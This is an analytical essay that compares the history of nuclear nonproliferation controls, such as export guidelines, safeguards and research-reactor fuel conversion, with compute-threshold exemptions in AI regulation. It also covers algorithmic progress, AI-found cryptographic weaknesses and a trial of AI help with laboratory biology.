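The exemption for denatured plutonium was a mistake, because the material would have resembled the reactor-grade plutonium that American weapons physicists later judged usable in a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists nuclear power plants as "not so safe". Nicholas Miller found that running reactors rarely preceded weapons programmes, which suggests a milder judgement, but the reactors he studied were of a different kind and usually under inspection.

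### The activities called dangerous

Mining was the weakest entry on the dangerous list. Ore is useless for weapons without the plants that process it, and uranium proved so plentiful that an international authority would have had to police a great many mines. Governments soon lost interest in controlling mining. In 1975, when exporting countries were enlarging their new group on nuclear sales, they decided not to invite Australia because its uranium would have been a reason to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon too (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*).

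The standard inspection agreement for NPT members, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, applies full safeguards only after uranium has been processed to a certain purity. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes such limits as essential at the time to keep the system affordable. But the consultants had wanted control of mines partly to provide warning, and Iraq later took uranium for its secret programme from these barely monitored early stages of processing. An international monopoly on mining was probably excessive, but it was also a mistake to leave mines almost entirely uninspected.

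Historians who follow Kemp would attribute more of the line's failure on enrichment to technology, because a ban is hard to enforce when a centrifuge plant fits in a small building. This explains secret plants better than open ones. Governments allowed Urenco's and Japan's plants because they wanted the fuel or trusted the owner, not because centrifuge technology forced them to.

Reprocessing is the clearest case of the line failing because of governments' choices, since the method has hardly changed. Governments never adopted the international authority, so they can't be said to have abandoned it. But the United States could have kept its reprocessing methods secret for longer, and exporters could have required the return of used fuel, as the Soviet Union did.

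The consultants had wanted to give research on atomic explosives to an international authority, but the nuclear-armed states do it themselves and keep most of the results secret. NPT members other than the five recognised nuclear powers have promised not to make atomic explosives, though Sweden's "protection research" showed how hard it is to say where forbidden work begins.

### Export rules after India's test

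The first repair to the line began before it had publicly failed. The NPT required safeguards on exported equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material, but did not define the phrase. In 1971 fifteen actual or potential exporters began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a definition. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they reached an understanding in 1972 and told the IAEA, which issued their list in September 1974, less than four months after India's test. Any item on this "trigger list" requires safeguards when exported. The rules were not legally binding, and France would not accept them because they were tied to a treaty it had refused to sign.

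Henry Kissinger wanted a group of nuclear suppliers that included France. He and his planning staff discussed the idea on 31 July 1974, and Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. To bring France in, Kissinger promised the group would act only by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

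By November 1975 the members had agreed on guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to use its imports for any nuclear explosion, including the kind India had called peaceful. An imported enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. On sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, the members agreed only to exercise restraint. The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978.

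Canada, Britain and the United States had proposed a stricter rule, under which suppliers would sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities and not just the imported items. Without this condition, a country could buy an inspected reactor and use what it learned in an uninspected one. France refused, partly because it regarded any link to the NPT as discriminatory.

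The United States adopted the condition alone in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which became law on 10 March and required full-scope safeguards for most new exports from 1979 or 1980. The president could waive the condition if it would seriously harm American interests, although Congress could object. The Act also called for an international authority that would guarantee fuel to countries without weapons only if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and put existing ones under international auspices. This was the most direct attempt to restore part of the 1946 line, but the authority was never created. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), the GAO, Congress's auditor, judged the law's short-term effect limited and recommended changes to make it more acceptable abroad.

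### Fourteen years without a meeting

After a full meeting in September 1977, the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet again until March 1991. President Carter was more interested in stopping reprocessing than in export lists, and had started an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle that he hoped would persuade other countries. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, later told Stewart that this had kicked full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". The study found no technical fix for the spread of weapons.

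Pakistan was buying centrifuge parts throughout this period. As early as 1976, British officials suspected that it wanted inverters for an enrichment plant. The trigger list did not cover these electrical devices, which also have ordinary industrial uses. In October 1978, a British trade official wrote that he accepted controls because there was no practicable alternative, though he still had misgivings about their effect on other trade. Britain then had to approach the other manufacturing countries separately. Its officials did not want to involve the Soviet Union, and France preferred informal contacts.

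Stewart thinks the suppliers could have coordinated these controls much better if they had kept meeting. That is plausible, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so continued meetings might only have slowed the growth of its programme.

The suppliers finally agreed on controls for such dual-use goods in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. On 3 April they also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports. France had removed the main obstacle to this condition the year before, when it decided to join the NPT. For enrichment and reprocessing technology, the suppliers could still agree only to exercise restraint.

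Powerful members soon made exceptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that Russia supplied India, and then China supplied Pakistan, though neither recipient had full-scope safeguards. The United States had created the group in response to India's test, but in 2005 President Bush promised India full civil nuclear cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). In 2008 the group exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition.

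### Inspection after Iraq

A stricter export condition would not have exposed Iraq's weapons programme, because Iraq had joined the NPT and already accepted full-scope safeguards. It hid part of the programme in buildings next to ones that IAEA inspectors were visiting. Under the 1971 agreement, inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared installations. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments regarded this as a confrontation, and the agency needed a compelling case. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin acknowledges that without the Gulf War, the agency might not have found the programme until Iraq revealed that it had a bomb.

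Some of these restrictions became less reasonable over time. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that enrichment and plutonium processing became cheaper and easier to obtain after 1970, which weakened the technical case for what inspectors could ignore. The 1946 consultants had wanted constant re-examination of such changes, but the IAEA did not begin a major review until 1991.

In May 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that countries can sign. It gives inspectors information about the whole fuel cycle, from mines to waste, and about factories that make items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site and ask for access elsewhere if they find inconsistencies. They can also take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

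Governments weakened the draft Additional Protocol to limit costs and the burden on industry. The final text is voluntary, requires reports of exports but not regular reports of imports, and leaves out dual-use goods. By March 2009, 90 NPT members had concluded an additional protocol. The members with several nuclear installations that had not done so included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran.

### Taking back the research reactor fuel

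The United States began converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel in 1978, twenty years after it had dropped Hafstad's limit, starting with the foreign reactors it had supplied. It did not restrict highly enriched fuel in licensed research reactors at home until February 1986, through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986). The Soviet Union, which had exported fuel enriched to as much as 80 per cent, moved towards 36 per cent from 1980 and adopted the 20 per cent target later that decade.

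Progress has been slow. In 2005 American officials planned to convert or close 105 reactors by 2014. By 2014 the list had grown to 200 and the deadline had moved to 2035. Many of the remaining reactors need a very intense supply of neutrons, which no approved low-enriched fuel could provide. NNSA, the American agency that runs the programme, announced the latest conversion, at Kyoto University, in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). Its count of 111 includes reactors that shut down. Hafstad's cap on each country's total has never been restored.

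### Why the repairs came late

| Gap | When it was exposed | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed list of equipment needing safeguards | NPT takes effect, March 1970 | Trigger list, September 1974 | 4½ years |
| No common export conditions | India's test, May 1974 | Guidelines, agreed November 1975 and published February 1978 | 1½ years to agree, nearly 4 to publish |
| American sales to countries with uninspected plants | India's test, May 1974 | Non-Proliferation Act, March 1978 | Nearly 4 years |
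| The same gap among other suppliers | India's test, May 1974 | Full-scope condition, April 1992 | Nearly 18 years |
| Dual-use goods | Pakistan's purchases, 1976 | Dual-use controls, April 1992 | 16 years |
| Undeclared plants | Iraq's programme, 1991 | Additional Protocol, May 1997 | 6 years |
| Highly enriched research fuel | Limit dropped, 1958 | Conversion programme, 1978 | 20 years to begin |

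These delays are counted only up to the date of each rule, and countries then took years to apply it. They would also be longer if counted from when each gap opened. Canada agreed to give India the reactor in 1956, 18 years before the test, and inspectors in Iraq were working under rules written two decades earlier.

Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Iraq's programme was a surprise, but Harold Knapp had warned about national reprocessing in 1955, and three governments were arguing for full-scope safeguards in 1975. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, complained that governments too often wait for a crisis instead of learning from past events (Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*).

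An exporting country that tightened its rules alone would lose sales to countries that had not, so each wanted its competitors to tighten theirs at the same time. The Zangger Committee aimed at "fair commercial competition", and French officials spoke of preventing distortions between suppliers. In 1975, one of Britain's aims for the guidelines was to avoid burdening its own nuclear industry unnecessarily. The suppliers decided by consensus, so the rules could tighten only as quickly as the most reluctant supplier would accept.

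Article IV of the NPT made delay easier to defend. Developing countries saw the suppliers as a cartel denying them something the treaty had promised, and France cited their likely anger as a reason for the suppliers not to meet again. The suppliers could refuse to sell a reprocessing plant, but they could not tell a treaty member in good standing that it had no right to build one.

No institution could overrule any of these governments. The IAEA's board could approve a better inspection agreement, but each country then had to accept it. A visible failure helped because it gave many governments a reason to agree at once. It also helped in 1991 that Iraq had just lost a war and had no influence over the agency's deliberations. The authority proposed in 1946 might have noticed the gaps sooner, but it could have met some of the same resistance.

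The rules could be loosened without a disaster to prompt the change. The American company that wanted to sell more tritium compounds filed its petition in May 1971, and the United States and its allies agreed to the change within a year. That was reasonable for a harmless product, but the decision to export weapons-grade reactor fuel was dangerous and still has not been fully reversed.

### Did the repaired system work?

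The best argument for these repairs is that few countries have the bomb. DeVolpi counted nine countries with nuclear weapons in 2015 and 185 without. Since India's test, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first weapons, and South Africa later gave up its weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues also report no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement. North Korea is only a partial exception, because it said it had left the treaty before it reprocessed the rods that inspectors had been watching.

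It is hard to give the later repairs much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan had all stopped pursuing them, for other reasons, before the suppliers agreed on full-scope safeguards in 1992. Only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states since then. That may be because the system works, but it may also be because fewer governments wanted a bomb after the Cold War. The rules have probably made weapons slower and more expensive to obtain, especially for countries that need foreign equipment.

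A count of nuclear-armed states also leaves out latency. Iran was under full-scope safeguards while it built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The changes to the 1946 line gave other governments a much better view of Iran's activities, at least until 2021, but no general rule required it to stop enriching at the level used for reactor fuel.

Reprocessing has stayed rare mainly because uranium is cheap, according to Pochon, who says that France is the only country to have adopted it at scale. The rules have done little to keep it rare. But more than twenty governments pledged in 2023 to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, which might raise the price of uranium enough to make reprocessing worthwhile. A bill before the US Congress would also encourage reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If more countries want reprocessing plants, the suppliers'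 agreement to show restraint will matter more than it has since the 1970s.

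## How have existing exemptions for low-risk AI held up?

The nuclear suppliers took nearly 18 years after India's test to agree on full-scope safeguards. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and California expected their AI rules to become outdated sooner, so from the start they included ways to revise them. Most of these rules exempt models below a certain size. None of the size limits appears to have changed since, although the United States abolished its own.

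### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach that threshold.

Regulators use training compute much as the IAEA uses the significant quantity, as a measurable ingredient that stands in for a danger they cannot measure directly. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), they use compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because governments can monitor it, since it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers. But the proposals for international agreements that the paper reviews would start regulation at anywhere from 10^21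 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

The comparison with plutonium is also limited because researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. A threshold set in FLOP does not reflect algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

### Three thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | What applies below it | Who can move it | Moved? |
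|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates the model | European Commission | Apparently not |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | No reporting, except for some biological models | Secretary of Commerce | No, but abolished in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | No duties under this law | State legislature | Apparently not |

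Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first. Developers of models below the threshold must still document them and respect copyright.

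The Act also has exemptions that do not depend on size. It does not apply to models developed solely for scientific research, or to most research and testing before a model goes on the market. Developers who publish a model openly under a free licence can skip much of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Like Article IV of the NPT, the exemption for scientific research depends on purpose, and a model built for research may be as capable as one built for sale.

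The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought more time. The Commission's proposal for the amendments did not change the 10^25 threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Lawmakers had agreed on the threshold in December 2023, more than two and a half years before those powers began.

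President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. This was an early attempt to set a separate threshold for a dangerous subject. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before anyone had revised either number.

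The US government has since moved towards judging models one at a time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Such a review can consider new capabilities that a fixed number would miss. But developers cannot look up which models it exempts, and outsiders cannot check whether it draws the line in a sensible place.

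In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency revise its compute threshold. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also starts at 10^26 FLOP and counts the compute used to modify a model after its original training. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a smaller company could train an equally capable model with fewer duties. This threshold is harder to change than the one in SB 1047 because the state's technology department can only recommend a new one, which the legislature would have to adopt by amending the law. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

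### Too many models above the line, and some missing below it

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A rule written for a few exceptional models would then cover a good part of the industry, which would waste developers' and regulators' time but would not leave a dangerous model unsupervised.

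Better training methods cause the opposite error. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate had continued for the three years after the EU's agreement, a developer could by December 2026 match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or one twenty-third of the compute. The plausible range implies a reduction of between sixfold and about 150-fold. Even at the slowest rate, models as capable as those lawmakers had considered risky enough to regulate could be trained with compute well below the threshold.

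This calculation may exaggerate the problem for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements follow this pattern, companies above the threshold get most of the benefit, and the exemption for small models becomes outdated more slowly than the average suggests.

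Developers can also improve a model without using much more compute in its initial training. Since late 2024 they have built models that work through a problem at length before answering, which uses extra compute each time someone runs the model. European and Californian law count the compute used in training, including later stages such as reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good results on practice tasks, but not the compute used to run the model.

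Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links faster progress to this period. Developers increased run-time compute and reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Progress sped up on three of the paper's four measures of capability. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions.

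OpenAI's own figures also suggest that initial training explains only part of recent progress. In November 2026, its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The scores are only roughly comparable because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units and tested them on little data.

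In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This does not show that the legal thresholds began to become outdated seven times as fast. Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute, which counts toward a threshold, or better methods, which do not. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up its initial training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with more compute. The jump would then be partly a delayed improvement that cannot be repeated. The data also come from one company, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring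 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures are better evidence that capability and training compute can diverge for years, in either direction, than of how fast they will diverge in future.

### When mathematics became a security problem

An AI system that is good at finding new methods in mathematics might break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yet a list of safe uses of AI written in 2025 would probably have included pure mathematics, because a proof cannot hurt anyone by itself and mathematicians publish their work for anyone to check.

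On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

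The work had much in common with AI's recent successes in mathematics. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. The AES attack is harder to check, and a computer-checked proof helps only if experts agree that it proves the right statement. Mathematicians have the same concern about AI proofs.

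According to VandeHei, in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the results.

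On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said in its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected the attacks to improve.

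Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

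Anthropic had published its July findings in full, but the difference may not reflect a change of mind about openness. The July attacks affected a proposed scheme and a simplified cipher, while the later findings concerned cryptography that people were relying on. The AEC had likewise left centrifuge research open in the 1950s until the machines were good enough to matter. According to the joint statement, finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument is reasonable, although both companies have a commercial interest in continuing the research.

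According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", so the encryption was no weaker in December than in 2025. Anyone who called AI mathematics harmless in 2025 would have been relying, probably without realising it, on nobody having found these weaknesses.

A compute threshold would not have separated the harmless work from the dangerous, since the same model can prove a theorem and look for a flaw in a cipher. The EU's research exemption would not have helped either, because it covers most testing before release, which is when the companies made their discoveries. The American government learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them.

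### A trial in a real laboratory

Biology is an unlikely candidate for a general exemption, but there is good evidence that AI gave beginners little help in the laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in research.

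The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Participants struggled particularly with a task that required the models to choose genetic sequences and reagents, because the models often got them wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

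The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the range still included no benefit. The AI group also got further than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but weak evidence that there was none.

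In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known kinds of weapon. The higher threshold covers help with novel ones.

The trial and the system card are compatible, mainly because they concern models released about a year apart. They also had different purposes. Hong and colleagues measured whether beginners finished a set of laboratory tasks within eight weeks, while Anthropic had to decide how cautiously to release a model that millions of people would use, some of them with more training than the participants. A company can reasonably add safeguards before anyone has proved them necessary. Anthropic had done so in May 2025, a month before the trial began, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule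 out that the model had reached a similar threshold.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's co-authors, had earlier proposed a randomised trial with non-experts as a test that might persuade policymakers that a model was dangerous. In Scholefield and colleagues' summary of his view, a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This reasoning holds for the model tested, but it gives no assurance about the next model, or about the same model after developers have given it better tools or more time to reason.

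Hong and colleagues put the date of the models in their paper's title and called for more laboratory tests as the models and their users improve. They finished the experiment on 22 August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. A legislator who exempted AI help with biology the day it was published would have been relying on evidence about an earlier generation of models. The finding about the mid-2025 models would still be correct, but the exemption would also cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

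## Would a fixed list of safe AI activities go out of date faster?

The 1946 consultants expected their line between safe and dangerous activities to be valid for a decade or two. An exemption based on the 2025 laboratory trial would have covered a newer generation of AI models within months. This suggests that a safe list, meaning a list of activities that regulators exempt because they judge them unable to contribute to the danger, would go out of date sooner in AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

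1. A safe list holds only while a large step separates each listed activity from the danger.
2. Better methods make that step smaller.
3. Methods improve faster in AI than they did in nuclear technology.
4. A safe list for AI therefore goes out of date faster.

### What keeps an activity safe

Radioactive tracers fit the first premise, since no new method has made such small amounts of material useful for a weapon. But national governments took up reprocessing without any change in method. A list can fail for political reasons even when the technology hasn't changed, so the pace of technical progress sets only an upper limit on how long the list could last.

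The step is also harder to measure in AI. An inspector can compare a stock of plutonium with a significant quantity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes limits on training compute, but it acknowledges in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Regulators can set a limit well below the compute used to train today's largest models, but they won't know how far that limit is from the dangerous amount.

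### Better methods help small training runs less

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and data sets from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

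At still smaller scales the gains may be lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have made training only 20 times as efficient over a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. An earlier study put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. Much of the difference comes from the switch from an older design to the transformer, which helps large models far more than small ones. These figures support Davidson's point that exemptions for small models go out of date more slowly.

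However, a small developer can start from a large developer's results through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a bigger one. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. Distillation is similar to supplying a hidden enrichment plant with reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. A rule that counts only the compute in the exempt run would miss the work that went into the original model.

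### How fast did enrichment improve?

Suppose that AI training becomes three times as efficient every year, close to the average for 2012 to 2023. A rough equivalent for enrichment is the power a plant needs. In 1960, Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about 4 megawatts, while a plant using gaseous diffusion, the method available in 1945, would need hundreds or perhaps thousands. If the diffusion plant needed 200 to 2,000 megawatts, the power requirement fell by a factor of 50 to 500. Spread evenly over the 15 years from 1945 to 1960, that is a 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold improvement each year.

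The comparison is rough because enrichment improved in a single jump, when engineers moved from one method to another. Counting only the five years from 1955 gives a yearly factor of 2.2 to 3.5, about as fast as the tripling assumed for AI. Part of the saving also came from building a smaller plant, since Oak Ridge supplied a national arsenal and Union Carbide was considering a small hidden plant. Electricity is only one cost of enrichment, but it matters for secrecy because a large power supply is hard to hide.

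The assumed tripling for AI is probably too low for large models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three earlier estimates, in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of one of the studies behind those figures, gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year in the Epoch AI article, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, Ho's includes the later stages of training.

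The table's third column uses these rates to give the compute needed after three years for a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP. The last column shows how many years the safety margin lasts if an exempt activity starts at a hundredth of the dangerous level. This is log 100 ÷ log *f*, where *f* is the yearly factor.

| Yearly factor | Basis | FLOP needed after three years | Life of a hundredfold margin |
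|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1.5 | Power for enrichment, 1945–1960 | | 11 to 18 years |
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Earlier AI estimates | 4 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 8 × 10^19 | 1.2 years |

The enrichment result happens to match the consultants' "decade or two". For AI, the same margin would last about two years by Ho's best guess.

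That guess is shaky. The published estimates that Ho collected for the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and they often depend on a few models whose training compute outsiders had to guess. Ho points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Better data and the advantage of new methods at large scale may explain some of this gain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by subjectively weighting different levels of capability, and its median estimate is about 16-fold a year.

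Even a twofold yearly gain would be faster than the long-run average for enrichment, so the third premise is probably right for large models. It may be wrong for the smallest training runs, because a gain of 1.35-fold a year is no faster than enrichment's. A list that exempted only those runs might last as long as the 1946 consultants hoped theirs would, but it would leave most of the AI industry subject to control.

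### A few years' notice

Large developers will usually reach a dangerous capability before small ones, which gives regulators some warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A developer could get the same ability with 10^24 FLOP after about four years if efficiency triples every year, or after two if it increases tenfold every year. A regulator who had tested the larger model could lower the threshold in the meantime.

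This depends on large developers reporting what they find, and on progress being reasonably steady. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. They also worry that methods other than today's deep learning might need far less compute. Relying on an average rate gives no protection against such a jump, and the centrifuge was an earlier example of one.

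If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, the warning disappears. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. They concluded that nobody could stop people from using these models, and proposed only to limit further training. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied, whereas Iran could ship its uranium to Russia and the United States could remove used fuel from Taiwan.

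### Kilograms and FLOP

Plutonium is also easier to regulate because a bomb needs kilograms of it, even if better methods make it cheaper to produce. A laboratory that handles milligrams will therefore stay safe. AI has no known minimum of this kind. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient training is possible. Chips also become cheaper, so more people can afford any given amount of compute.

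Defences can improve as well. Once banks and governments have moved to encryption that resists the new attacks, a mathematician could safely publish a method for breaking the old kind, and that work could go back on a safe list. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders will always catch up. They suggest that attack may stay cheaper than defence for biological weapons, and they expect attackers to have the advantage for a time even where defenders win in the end. Defenders may catch up in some activities and not in others, which is a good reason to assess each exemption separately.

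A cautious list has drawbacks too, as the 1946 restriction on uranium mining did. The proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would cover models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, although MIRI does not consider current models dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI acknowledges that setting the threshold too low would forgo a huge amount of value. A run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies that have no prospect of building a superintelligence.

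### Breakout in a data centre

Although running an existing model is an obvious candidate for a safe list, the chips used for it can also train new models. The owner of a large data centre is therefore in much the same position as the owner of an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel, because what each facility can do matters more than its current use.

Scher and colleagues propose keeping all groups of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, in declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working efficiently, they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the proposed ban at 10^24.

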